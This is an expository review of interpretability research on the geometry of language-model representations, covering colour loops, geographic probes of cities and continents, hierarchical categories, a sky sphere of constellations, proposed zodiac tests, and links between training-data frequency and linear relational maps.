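Even in models that process images, colour names seem to distort how colours are represented. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that the representations of 100 evenly spaced hues from a colour wheel formed a closed loop, but the hues that English speakers call "green" bunched together.

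### Distance along a curve

A loop can have its colours in the right order and still distort the distances between them. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, explain how a model could preserve distances on a loop that looks bent and uneven. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between each pair, such as hues on a colour wheel, and suppose that each value z has a vector φ(z) of length 1. If nearby values have nearby vectors and no two values share a vector, the vectors must form the same kind of shape as the values, so a circle of hues becomes a closed loop.

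They also assume that, for two values a short distance d apart, the cosine similarity of the vectors depends only on d² and falls as d grows. If g is that function, then for vectors of length 1

‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0) d²

Every small step of length d on the colour wheel therefore becomes a step of length √(−2g′(0)) × d on the loop. These steps add up, so distances along the loop are proportional to distances around the wheel however much the loop bends, though straight-line distances across the loop are not necessarily proportional.

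Modell and colleagues tested this on colours, using names from a survey by the web comic XKCD and vectors from an OpenAI text-embedding model. In the first three principal components, the colours formed a rough loop in the order of the colour wheel: red, purple, blue, green, yellow, orange and back to red. The researchers estimated distances along the loop by stepping between neighbouring points, and they call the match with the wheel only "weakly plausible". The same test on days of the year gave a correlation of 0.97.

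The choice of colours made a ring more likely. The researchers removed dull and very bright colours, names that did not obviously refer to a colour, and some other outliers. The remaining colours differed mainly in hue, so a model that captures colour similarity at all might arrange them in a ring. The full set would need a solid shape, with greys in the middle and lightness as another dimension.

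Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found something closer to this in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, where the colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface that varied in hue and lightness. When they steered activations between the averages for different values of a concept, the output probabilities changed smoothly on tasks such as naming the colour of a hex code (six characters that specify a colour on a screen).

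That is some evidence that the model uses the surface. But a smooth change from "blue" to "green" could just be a blend of two answers, as it could for the weekdays. Colours allow a better test because English has words for the shades in between. If the positions between blue and green stand for real colours, "teal" should become the most likely answer partway between them.

### Loops made of separate features

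Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, propose that models build their representations from basic, indivisible features, and that curved shapes appear when several of these are active together. In their account, the representation of a text x is a sum

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + z₃(x)a₃ + …

where zᵢ(x) is how active feature i is and aᵢ is its fixed direction. Only a few features are active for any one text.

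Suppose one feature responds to blue and another to green, and their directions are at right angles. Blue has activations (1, 0), green has (0, 1) and teal has (0.5, 0.5). Teal is then 0.71 units from both blue and green, which are 1.41 units apart. The order blue, teal, green comes entirely from the activations. If features like these covered the colour wheel, with each responding to some of the same colours as the next, the colours would form a closed loop.

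Peng and colleagues tested this with a sparse autoencoder of 131,072 features they had trained on vectors from Google's Gemini embedding model. They chose eight features that responded to colours and recorded their activations for 374 hex codes. They ignored the features' directions, so each colour became a list of eight numbers. The principal components of these lists had much the same shape as those of the original 3,072-dimensional vectors. The features also responded to colours in ordinary text and in paintings.

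This was more a demonstration than a strict test, because the researchers chose the eight features and filtered the colours after exploring the data. The result also doesn't show that the basic units are separate features. Engels and colleagues pointed out that a sparse autoencoder can cover a continuous circle with many features that have similar directions, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. The activations of those features would also trace the loop.

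### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

Features that tile neighbouring stretches of a curve should have similar directions, and a larger autoencoder may simply cut the curve into more tiles. Peng and colleagues instead expect the similarity to fade as autoencoders grow, because small ones mix several basic features into one direction and large ones separate them. In their autoencoders, the median cosine similarity between features for words beginning with "a", such as those beginning with "ab" or "ap", fell from 0.14 to 0.01 when the number of features grew from 32,768 to 131,072, though the researchers also let twice as many features be active at once. The same measurement for neighbouring colours would be more informative, because letters have no continuous values between them.

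Another test is whether the features keep the same positions on the colour wheel when autoencoders are trained on different data. Basic features should, but a loop can be divided into eight stretches in many equally good ways, so the boundaries might instead fall at different hues. Across all topics, Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of the directions in an autoencoder with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger one. When they compared pairs of autoencoders with 16,384 features, each trained on a different set of texts, 26% to 59% of the directions matched. That is more stability than critics of sparse autoencoders might expect, but many features still had no match, and they do not report figures for colours alone.

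Interventions could test the accounts more directly. If teal is a sum of separate blue and green features, removing the green one should leave an ordinary blue. If teal is a point on a curved surface, the same change could push the activation off the surface and have an unpredictable effect. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this as a reason why steering with single features often fails. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) shows how to intervene using a curve instead. Modell fitted a curve to Llama 2 7B's activations for the release dates of songs, films and books, then shifted the model's answers towards chosen years by adding points on the curve to the activations. Nobody seems to have published both interventions, removing a single feature and adding points from a fitted curve or surface, for colours in the same model.

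The answer could also be a mixture. In small networks trained to compress lists of the words in internet text, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* found that features which tend to occur together can also end up with related directions, especially when training penalises large weights. Overlapping activity and similar directions would then both contribute to the loop. The sum above gives a way to measure each part, since the squared distance between two colours x and y is

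‖f(x) − f(y)‖² = Σᵢⱼ ΔᵢΔⱼ (aᵢ · aⱼ), with Δᵢ = zᵢ(x) − zᵢ(y)

If the directions are all at right angles and have length 1, only the terms with i = j remain, and the activations alone determine the distance. A researcher could compute the distances between colours twice, once with the real directions and once as if they were all at right angles, and compare both sets with CIELAB. If the real directions match human vision no better, any resemblance to human vision comes from the activations.

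## Continents, countries and states: maps, clusters and hierarchies

Continents have no natural order, and people do not agree on how many there are. A language model could represent them in several ways. It could store seven unrelated entries, all equally far apart. It could give each continent a position on a map, with Europe near Africa and far from Australia. Or it could make continents the top level of a tree, above countries and cities.

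No published study seems to have tested which of these layouts models use for the names of the seven continents. The existing evidence is about cities, countries and states within continents. Models hold a lot of information about where places are, but most of it is about which country a place is in.

### Reading coordinates from a name

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places through the Llama 2 models. They fitted linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activation at the last token of its name. On places left out of the fitting, the probes explained 88% of the variation in coordinates for the smallest model and 91% for the largest. More flexible probes raised these figures by at most two percentage points.

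Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe can produce a map that the model does not have. Suppose a model has a separate, unrelated direction for each country, such as "in France" or "in Japan". The probe can multiply each direction by that country's coordinates and add up the results. This places every location at the centre of its country, but the geography comes entirely from the labels used to fit the probe.

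To test this, they left out one whole country at a time. They did the same with US states and New York City boroughs, using separate sets of places. For each place, the error is the share of other places whose predicted positions are closer to its correct location than its own predicted position is. A perfect probe scores 0% and a random one 50%. These are the results for the largest model.

| Region | Error when the region is in the training data | Error when it is left out |
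|---|---|---|
| Countries | 7.1% | 16.4% |
| US states | 12.1% | 18.8% |
| New York boroughs | 26.2% | 43.3% |

The probes did worse on regions left out of their training data, but still better than chance. They tended to place a missing country correctly relative to other places but at the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a map, because a model with directions for larger regions could produce the same result. For example, a direction for "Scandinavia" would lead a probe to place Norway near Sweden even if the model had no map.

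### Leaving out a whole continent

A harder test is to train a probe without one continent and then test it on that continent. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) did this with the same places, grouped into Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania. When the places were split at random, probes on Llama 2 7B explained 89% of the variation in both latitude and longitude. When each continent was left out in turn, the probes did worse than always guessing the overall average (R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude).

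The median error for places in the Americas was 152 degrees of longitude. By a rough estimate, placing them all at the average longitude of the other four continents would give about the same error. The simplest fit predicts that average for a left-out member of a set whose members are unrelated, so on this test the continents look more like separate entries than positions on a map.

The test is harsh, though, because the probe treats longitude as a straight scale from −180 to 180 degrees. The Americas and Oceania are near the ends of that scale, so a probe trained without them has to extrapolate. In another model, Pythia-2.8B, the median error for Oceania was 181 degrees, even though no two places on Earth can be more than 180 degrees of longitude apart. Predicting each place's three-dimensional coordinates on a globe would be fairer.

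Barenholtz also tried to predict places' coordinates without a language model. The averaged GloVe vectors of the words in a place's name explained 47% of the variation in latitude and 53% in longitude. Another set of fixed vectors, with one for each Wikipedia article, explained 79% of both, about as much as Pythia-2.8B. These vectors reflect which words appear near mentions of each place. The names of eastern places had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising", while the names of western places had vectors closer to those of American universities such as Purdue.

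This helps explain an older result. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) found only limited geographic information in the models of the time, though the larger ones did best. The paper suggested that such knowledge can come from word statistics.

Llama 2 is clearly more accurate than the fixed vectors, with a median error of 758 kilometres compared with 2,448 for the Wikipedia vectors. But most of its advantage comes from putting places in the right country. Guessing the average position of a place's true country would explain 96% to 97% of the variation, more than any of the models does. When Barenholtz removed everything in Llama's activations that a linear map could predict from the country, the probes explained at most 1%.

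What remained still put places in roughly the right order within their countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Llama 2 therefore represents some geography finer than country membership. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that a model might locate a place by combining reference points at several scales, in which case the layout would combine a map with a hierarchy.

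### Slow patterns across the United States

The 48 contiguous US states are all in one country, so country membership can't explain how a model arranges them. If the model treated the states as unrelated, their representations would vary equally along 47 dimensions.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* takes the theory that explains the circle of months and applies it to the states. The researchers assumed that the co-occurrence of two states falls off exponentially with the distance between their centres. Because the states do not form a regular grid, the eigenvectors have no simple formula, and the researchers computed them numerically. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the map, like a gradual change from one coast to the other, and later ones vary faster.

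Word embeddings from Wikipedia, a text-embedding model and Gemma 2 2B all had similar slowly varying patterns in their top components. The match to the theory is qualitative, and the researchers chose its two parameters by eye, although the predicted patterns hardly depend on them. They also left out Gemma's first component, which responded mainly to states with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia. The largest difference between the representations of a small set's members can therefore come from how their names are written. "North America" and "South America" could easily look close for the same reason.

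The theory also implies that places are harder to read from a model than dates. The bound on a linear probe's squared error shrinks as 1/√r for a map and 1/r for a timeline, where r is the number of components. Halving the bound therefore takes about four times as many components for a map and twice as many for a timeline.

### A globe fits better than a flat map

Tiblias and colleagues used supervised multidimensional scaling to compare how well different shapes fit language models' representations of cities around the world. Their prompts named the home cities of three people and asked who lived closest to one of them. In Llama 3.2 3B, a sphere scored 2.29 and a flat map at most 2.07 (higher is better), which means the sphere had about a fifth less error. The sphere also scored highest in Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 2 2B.

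A flat map is bound to misplace some cities. It puts Fiji and Samoa almost the full width of the map apart, because they are on opposite sides of the 180-degree line. For longitude alone, *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.93 when longitude is treated as a circle and 0.70 when it is treated as a line, in an embedding model from Google.

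In all three models that Tiblias and colleagues tested, a shape based on distances along the Earth's surface came second to the sphere, which uses straight-line distances through the Earth. Three coordinates can reproduce straight-line distances exactly but not surface distances, so the sphere should come first even if a model represented the globe perfectly.

The spherical layout does not show whether models have a map, because a linear projection can arrange separate country directions on a globe as easily as on a plane. In a plot for Gemma, cities clustered by continent, and the clusters were in the right relative positions. This plot is the closest thing to a published map of the continents, but the researchers fitted the projection using the cities' coordinates.

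There is also little evidence that the models used the globe to answer the question. They were right 49% to 55% of the time, and guessing between the two remaining people would be right half the time.

### Categories as corners and levels at right angles

Other research starts from categories that have no order. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied the last step of a model, which computes each token's logit as the dot product of the final activation and that token's output vector.

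They define a vector for a concept such as "animal" by what happens when someone adds it to the final activation. It should make animal words more likely, but it should not change the balance between mammals and birds. Let ℓ be the concept's vector and g(y) the output vector for word y, after a transformation that centres the output vectors and removes the correlations between their dimensions. Park and colleagues prove that such a vector must satisfy

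ℓ · g(y) = b if y is an animal word, and 0 otherwise

with the same constant b for every animal. "Cat" is therefore exactly as much an animal as "dog".

In this theory, a category such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish is a polytope, a shape with one corner for each member. For natural categories it is a simplex, though not necessarily a regular one. The levels of a hierarchy are at right angles:

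ℓ(animal) · [ℓ(bird) − ℓ(mammal)] = 0

ℓ(animal) · [ℓ(bird) − ℓ(animal)] = 0

The first equation means that the direction for "animal" is independent of the difference between birds and mammals. The second means that the vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular component specific to birds. If continents worked this way, pushing a model towards "Asia" would make Japan and India more likely without favouring either one.

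Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2B with WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They chose 593 groups of nouns and 364 of verbs, each with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. For each group, they estimated the concept's vector from 70% of the words and measured how far the other 30% lay along it, on a scale where 1 is a perfect member. The held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored about 0.

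They also added the vectors to final activations. Moving from one parent concept to another substantially changed the balance between words in the two parents, but hardly affected the balance between words in the child concepts.

### The same shapes from nonsense

The blog post *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* reports that the right angles and simplices also appear for meaningless categories. It repeats the analysis on five lists of random words, one of which included "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". The lists formed a simplex, as the animal categories had, and gave the same right angles. Joy and sadness were also at right angles, although the authors expected them to point in opposite directions.

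They attribute this to the number of dimensions. The typical cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions is about 1/√n. For Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, that is 0.02, which corresponds to an angle just over one degree from a right angle.

The right angles between levels can also come from unrelated groups. Suppose five groups have vectors e₁ to e₅, each of length 1 and all at right angles, and that the vector for their parent is the average, p = (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄ + e₅)/5. Then p · p = 1/5, and p · e₁ = p · e₂ = 1/5 too. It follows that

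p · (e₁ − e₂) = 0 and p · (e₁ − p) = 0

These are the two equations of the hierarchy, but the five groups have nothing in common. Park and colleagues estimate a parent's vector from all the words below it, so that vector should be fairly close to an average of those words' vectors.

The objection is weaker for joy and sadness. In the theory of Park and colleagues, joy and sadness are members of one category, so they should be two corners of a simplex, not opposites. Adding the difference between their vectors steers from one to the other, and this works in both directions.

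The shuffled control also resolves part of the objection. New animal words lie along the vector for "animal", but new words from a random list do not lie along that list's vector. The evidence that models represent categories is therefore still sound. The simplices and right angles add little to that evidence. For the seven continents, they would not be evidence of a shared layout, because seven unrelated names would produce them too.

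### How word counts can produce a tree

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) derive a prediction that random groups would not meet. They assume that the co-occurrence of two words depends only on the number of steps between them in the WordNet hierarchy, and falls as that number grows. Their proof is for trees in which every branch splits in two.

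Swapping the two branches below any point in the tree leaves all the distances unchanged. If a pattern is +1 on one branch, −1 on the other and 0 elsewhere, the branches' contributions to any word outside them cancel, because that word is equally far from both. Multiplying the pattern by the co-occurrence matrix therefore leaves it zero outside the two branches and opposite in sign between them. The first eigenvector depends only on a word's level in the tree. Among the eigenvectors that separate branches, those for the broadest splits come first because they have the largest eigenvalues.

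Four countries are enough to show how this works. Let each country have similarity 1 to itself, a to the other country on its continent, and b to the two on the other continent. With Japan and India on one side and France and Spain on the other, the eigenvalues are

- 1 + a + 2b, for the constant pattern that centring removes
- 1 + a − 2b, for the split between Asia and Europe
- 1 − a, twice, for the splits within each continent

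The continents separate first whenever a is larger than b. If a and b are equal, the four countries form a regular tetrahedron, as the four seasons would if they were unrelated.

A tree layout can look almost like a simplex. Nava and Wyart fitted the curve 1.967 × e^(−1.235d) to words for organisms, where d is the number of steps between two words in the tree. Countries on the same continent are two steps apart, and those on different continents are four. If four countries, two on each of two continents, followed the same curve, the split between continents would account for 37% of the variation, compared with 33% for four unrelated entries.

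In both word embeddings and Gemma 2B's output vectors, the leading patterns for organisms separated plants from animals first, then finer groups such as birds and fish from each other. Nava and Wyart conclude that the hierarchical geometry is real, but that word statistics can produce its approximate right angles without a special mechanism for handling hierarchies.

### Continents as parents

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) covers a tree of five continents, 22 subregions, 263 countries and territories, and about 28,000 cities and other places. For each level, the researchers used prompts such as "Osaka is part of" to approximate the model's step from a place to the larger place containing it with a linear map. They then ran the map backwards from each larger place to find a direction for "part of Japan" or "part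 of Asia".

The maps were built from places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on places in Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the correct parent 68% of the time, averaged over the levels, compared with 41% for averaging the activations of a parent's children. Subtracting the direction for a place's real parent and adding the one for another parent made the model more likely to answer with the new parent than the real one in 67% of cases. For example, it made Japan a more likely answer than India for the Indian city of Silvassa.

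So the step from child to parent carries over to continents left out of the fitting, unlike the coordinate probes. But Sakata and colleagues had an easier test, because they could use the activation for the parent's own name and kept only facts the model already answered correctly.

The result also depends mostly on the lower levels. The step from subregion to continent is hardly a test, because names such as "Eastern Asia" and "Northern Africa" already include the continent. The experiment shows that models consistently connect cities to countries and countries to subregions, but it shows very little about how they arrange the continents.

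### When most of the answers are Antarctica

Data about continents are often unbalanced. Of the places that Barenholtz grouped by continent, 31% were in the Americas and only 7% in Africa. In one comparison, only four of the 5,984 test places were in Antarctica.

The opposite imbalance would be even more misleading. Suppose a researcher asks a model which continent each landmark in a set is on, and 74% of the landmarks are in Antarctica. A model that always answers "Antarctica" will score 74%, although its average accuracy across the seven continents will be 14%, the same as guessing. A model that scores 80% and gets every Antarctic landmark right will have got only about 23% of the others right.

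The imbalance can also create a false layout. Suppose the model stores the seven continents as unrelated, equidistant points. If each continent had the same number of landmarks, the first principal component would hold 17% of the variation between continents. With 74% of the landmarks in Antarctica and the rest spread evenly over the other six continents, it would hold 51%. The plot would show Antarctica at one end and the other six continents bunched together at the opposite end, which readers could easily mistake for a scale from remote to populated, or from south to north.

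Averaging the activations for each continent first, and then giving the seven averages equal weight, avoids this problem. A direct test of the continent names could compare the 21 distances between those averages with distances on a globe. It would need to account for the shared word in "North America" and "South America", and for "Australia" also being a country. A researcher who trains a probe to predict positions on the globe would need to fit it to six continents and check where it places the seventh, because a probe can fit all seven to any layout, just as it can arrange the four seasons in a ring in any order.

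## Constellations and zodiac signs: positions on the sky

Astronomers divide the sky into 88 constellations. Each has a known position, so researchers can run a kind of held-out test that nobody seems to have published for the seven continents. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, ran such a test on seven open models and found that six of them arrange constellations and stars roughly as they appear in the sky. No similar study seems to exist for the twelve zodiac signs, which share most of their names with constellations but appear in very different kinds of text.

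### Predicting one object from the rest

The study covered 188 objects: all 88 constellations, the 85 brightest stars, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters. Each constellation counted as a single point at the centre of its area. Berdnikov and Liokumovich put every name into 25 unfinished sentences, such as "the closest constellation to X is" and "stargazers spot X right beside". None mentioned coordinates. They ran all 4,700 prompts through models with 32 to 235 billion parameters and recorded the activation at the last token in every layer.

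They then reduced the activations to their top eight principal components and fitted a linear map from these components to positions on a sphere. They fitted the map with one object left out, predicted that object's position, and repeated this for each of the 188 objects.

At best, the predictions explained 65% to 85% of the variation in position, depending on the model, with median errors of 12 to 21 degrees. A random guess would typically be 90 degrees off. Constellations usually have a radius of 10 to 15 degrees, so a typical prediction lands near the edge of the right constellation or in one next to it.

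The limit of eight components makes this much stronger evidence than the result of a probe flexible enough to arrange seven weekdays in any circle. If the 188 objects were unrelated, they would span 187 dimensions, and any eight would hold only about 4% of the variation.

However, leaving out one object is an easier test than leaving out a region. When Betelgeuse is left out, the map can still use Orion, Rigel and the Orion Nebula, so its prediction can improve just because the model groups stars with their constellation. Leaving out a quarter of the sky at a time would be a harder test. Probes for places on Earth failed a similar one, in which a whole continent was left out.

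### A sphere or a flat chart

Astronomers give positions as right ascension and declination, which are like longitude and latitude for the sky. A model could have learned these as a flat chart, with a break where right ascension jumps from 360 degrees back to 0. The stars Scheat and Alpheratz, two corners of the Great Square of Pegasus, are 14 degrees apart in the sky but would be 344 degrees apart on that chart.

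Berdnikov and Liokumovich compared the two layouts by writing the squared distance between two objects' activations as a weighted sum:

‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖² ≈ Σ β꜀ (cᵢ − cⱼ)²

Here c stands for each of five coordinates, three for the sphere and two for the chart (right ascension and declination), and β꜀ is the weight of that coordinate. Declination is almost the same as the sphere's north–south coordinate, so the method can't separate those two. The sphere's other two coordinates had clearly positive weights, while right ascension had a weight of zero or less.

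This comparison avoids one of the problems with the globe of cities because it does not project the activations onto known positions. But it rules out a flat chart only in the top eight components, and a model could have one elsewhere. The researchers also checked whether stars further from Earth lay further from the centre of the sphere, as they would in a three-dimensional map of space, and found no consistent relation.

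Berdnikov and Liokumovich believe this is the first curved layout with more than one dimension that can't be split into simpler ones. That claim may be too strong. Tiblias and colleagues had already fitted a sphere to cities, and jacob_drori, in *there is a globe in your llm*, had trained probes to read landmarks as points on a globe.

### Ripples on the sphere

The theory that explains the circle of months also applies to a sphere. If the co-occurrence of two objects depends only on the angle between them, the eigenvectors are spherical harmonics, waves on the surface of a sphere. They come in sets of 2ℓ + 1, where ℓ is 1, 2, 3 and so on. The first three are the coordinates of a point on a globe. The next five bend the globe in extra dimensions, just as the twice-yearly wave bends the ring of months into a saddle.

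Storan and colleagues found these sets in roughly the predicted order in five of the seven models. In Mistral Large 2, the first four components matched the first set best, the next four matched the second, and the components after those began to match the third. The first set seems to fill four components instead of three because it overlaps with a direction that separates stars from constellations.

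The table shows their results at each model's best layer. The middle column is the share of the variation in similarity between objects that the angle between them explains. The last column is the share of the variation in position that a linear map recovers from 16 components. Storan and colleagues fitted and tested this map on the same data, so even unrelated data would score about 9%.

| Model | Similarity explained by angle | Position recovered |
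|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 58.1% | 92.8% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 49.0% | 90.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 48.4% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.0% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.5% | 89.8% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 23.8% | 83.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.2% | 63.4% |

Even in the best model, the angle explains only about three fifths of the variation in similarity, so the activations also reflect other things about the objects.

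Storan and colleagues then looked for the same layout in word counts. They searched 24 old astronomy books for ones in which objects close together in the sky also appeared close together in the text. They found four, all guides that lead the reader from one object to the next. Vectors computed from these books placed 39 objects on a rough sphere, with an average cosine similarity of 0.55 to their true positions, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions. The figures for Mistral were 0.92 and 0.12. In simulations, it took 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind to reach Mistral's level.

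The match is partly due to selection, because the researchers chose books in which co-occurrence follows positions on the sky and did not repeat that selection for the shuffled control. Still, only about one book in 24 should pass the selection by chance. General Wikipedia text showed no such relation, despite having 130 times as many words as the four guides. Many star names, such as "peacock" and "mimosa", have other meanings in that text. The result shows that word counts can produce a sphere, but not that the models learned theirs from star guides.

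### The layout depends on the question

Berdnikov and Liokumovich also tried 25 prompts on other subjects, such as "the temperature of X is" and "in mythology, X represents". With these prompts, the sphere almost disappeared from the top eight components. A weak form of it was still readable with 32 components, but it faded in later layers.

The researchers first tried a more varied list of prompts and kept the type that worked best, which asked about close neighbours and made it clear that the subject was the night sky. The headline scores therefore come from the prompts that showed the layout most clearly.

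The sphere might reflect the arrangement of the model's likely answers. At the end of "the closest constellation to Orion is", the model is about to produce a name, so its activation probably contains traces of likely answers such as Taurus and Gemini. Two objects with the same neighbours would then have similar activations. A separate list of neighbours for each object could be enough to produce the sphere, because blending the vectors of nearby objects favours the same slow waves as co-occurrence does. Looking for the sphere at the object's own name, before the model has processed the rest of the question, would help distinguish these possibilities.

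### The model without a clear sphere

The sphere is much harder to find in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, than in the other six models. OpenAI trained this model on text in a special conversation format, so Berdnikov and Liokumovich repeated the test in that format, but the sphere became even weaker.

Yet gpt-oss-120b could give accurate coordinates when allowed to reason first. Asked for the right ascension and declination of the 100 objects that are not constellations, it placed over 70% of them within one degree. The other reasoning models did about as well.

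A model can therefore compute how the members of a set relate without having a prominent layout of them. It could look up two coordinates stored separately for each star, then calculate the angle between any two stars. Even in the models with a clear sphere, the layout is too coarse to be the source of such accurate coordinates, and nobody has intervened on it to find out what the models use it for.

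The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the models reasoned before giving coordinates, but the activations came from prompts they continued without reasoning, so the activations would miss any layout that formed during reasoning. Second, gpt-oss-120b does have a faint sphere, since its 63.4% is far above the 9% expected from unrelated data. It would help to count how often each model names a real neighbour when it completes the original prompts. If gpt-oss-120b does so as often as the others, it does not need a clear sphere for that task either.

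### Three ways to arrange the zodiac

The zodiac has twelve signs in a fixed cycle from Aries to Pisces. Each covers about a month of birthdays, so a model might represent the signs as a circle, like the one for months. Astrologers also assign each sign an element, in the repeating order fire, earth, air and water, so Aries, Leo and Sagittarius are all fire signs despite being four places apart. A model could arrange the signs by date or by element, or represent them as twelve unrelated entries.

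Research on cyclic sets has covered weekdays, months, hours and compass directions but not zodiac signs, so the closest evidence comes from sparse autoencoders. Neuronpedia lists a direction in Llama 3.1 8B labelled "astrological signs". It also has an entry labelled "zodiac signs" and another whose label mentions constellation names too. It lists a similar direction for astrology in Gemma 2 2B and one for Aquarius alone in the tiny model Pythia-70M. Like the labels for military rank, these show at most that models recognise the topic and one of its members. The Aquarius direction could represent a separate item or part of a circle of signs.

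The formula for the months can be used to roughly estimate when each layout would appear. Suppose each sign has a similarity of 1 to itself, a to each of the two adjacent signs, e to each of the two others with the same element, and 0 to the rest. The wave that completes one cycle a year then has an eigenvalue of 1 + 1.73a − e, and the wave that completes three has one of 1 + 2e.

The first wave places the signs around a ring in date order. The second places them at the corners of a square, with the three signs of each element (fire, earth, air or water) sharing a corner. The ring comes first only if a is more than 1.73 times e. The similarities below are invented. Twelve unrelated entries would have 18% of their variation in any plane.

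| Similarity to neighbours (a) | Similarity within element (e) | Variation in the date ring | Variation in the element square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 28% | 24% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 26% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 17% | 31% |

All three rows meet the condition that *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* gives for a circle, but which wave is strongest depends on what people write about the signs.

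### What people write about the signs

Much of that writing is about personality. MIT Sloan, describing research on astrological stereotypes in China, reports that people use the signs to judge character and make decisions about dating and jobs. *Knowing When to Critique* (2025), a paper about reasoning in language models, includes a model's answer to a question about Libras' personality. The answer gives their birth dates, ruling planet (Venus) and traits such as diplomacy and indecision, but not the constellations near Libra.

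The birth dates could produce a ring even if the signs rarely appeared together, just as seasonal words kept the months in order after Karkada and colleagues deleted every pair of months. The other details link signs in ways that don't follow the calendar. For example, Venus rules both Taurus and Libra, which are five signs apart.

Horoscopes may do little to distinguish the signs. Discover's *Horror scoped* describes a count of the words in 22,000 Yahoo horoscopes, in which common words such as "feel", "life" and "love" appeared for every sign.

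"Cancer" far more often means the disease, and "Leo" is also a first name, so both could end up out of place among the signs, as "May" does among the months.

### From constellations to signs

The zodiac constellations lie close to the ecliptic, the great circle that the sun appears to follow through the sky over a year. Any model with an accurate sky sphere therefore also has a ring of zodiac constellations in the right order. They are about 30 degrees apart on average, so with typical errors of 12 to 21 degrees, some neighbours might swap places, but most of the order should be correct. Berdnikov and Liokumovich have released their activations for all twelve, so other researchers could check this without running a model.

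Such a ring would be weak evidence of how models represent the signs. The sphere faded when prompts were about temperature or mythology, and "Her sign is Leo, so she" is no closer to the night sky than those prompts were. A test of the signs would need sentences about people and birthdays, and it should avoid questions such as "What sign comes two after Leo?", because these might create the circle they are meant to detect. *visualize cyclical structure in llama model*, a post about a tool that draws such shapes for Llama 3 8B, raises the same concern about questions on weekdays.

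If a ring did appear in sentences about people, its alignment with the months would help show whether it came from the sky or the calendar. Its order would not, because both give the same order. In astrology, Leo covers birthdays from late July to late August, but in the northern hemisphere the constellation is highest on April evenings. A ring learned from astrology should put Leo near August, and one learned from stargazing guides should put it near April.

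Ophiuchus offers another check, because this constellation lies on the ecliptic between Scorpius and Sagittarius but is not a sign in traditional astrology. It should fall between those two on a ring that comes from the sky, but there is no reason to expect it to have a place on one that comes from birth dates.

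## Training frequency, set size and order as predictors

The zodiac signs and the months are both cycles of twelve, but people write about the months far more often. If someone finds a clear circle for the months and none for the signs, frequency is an obvious explanation. A set's size and whether its members have an order might also predict whether it has a shared layout. The evidence for frequency is the most direct, but it is correlational and concerns links between two sets, not the layout of one. When researchers changed the order of a set's members in experiments, the models' layouts changed too. The evidence about size is mostly indirect.

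### One linear map for a whole relation

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied facts that link two sets, such as countries and their largest cities. They measured how well a single linear map, called a linear relational embedding, could take every member of the first set to its partner in the second.

Take the prompt "The largest city in Peru is". Let s be the activation for "Peru" at a middle layer, and let o be the final activation, from which the model produces "Lima". The layers in between are not linear, but a straight-line approximation may still be good enough:

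o ≈ Ws + b

For each of eight example countries, the researchers calculate how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. They average the eight resulting tables to get W, rather than fitting W to the correct answers. The constant b is the average of what remains. The map tends to underestimate the changes, so the researchers correct it with a scaling factor for each relation.

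The main score, causality, is the share of edits to the model's activations that change its answer as intended. For example, the researchers run the map backwards to work out how the activation for "Peru" would have to change for the answer to be "Tokyo". They then make that change and check whether the model's answer switches.

### Frequency thresholds

Merullo and colleagues started with 25 factual relations but dropped the one linking landmarks to continents because 74% of its answers were Antarctica. They tested GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, a family of models with public training text and checkpoints. For OLMo, they searched about two trillion tokens and counted how often the two halves of each fact appeared in the same training sequence.

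A relation's causality score correlated more strongly with the average number of these co-occurrences (0.82) than with how often the first term (0.66) or the second term (0.59) appeared. Average causality rose above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had co-occurred about 1,000 times in OLMo 7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo 1B. The smallest model needed the most co-occurrences, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

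The thresholds held throughout training. Relations that had passed them after 41 billion tokens, about 2% of OLMo 7B's training, were already very likely to have a good linear map. The correlation is therefore less likely to be just an effect of how long a model has trained.

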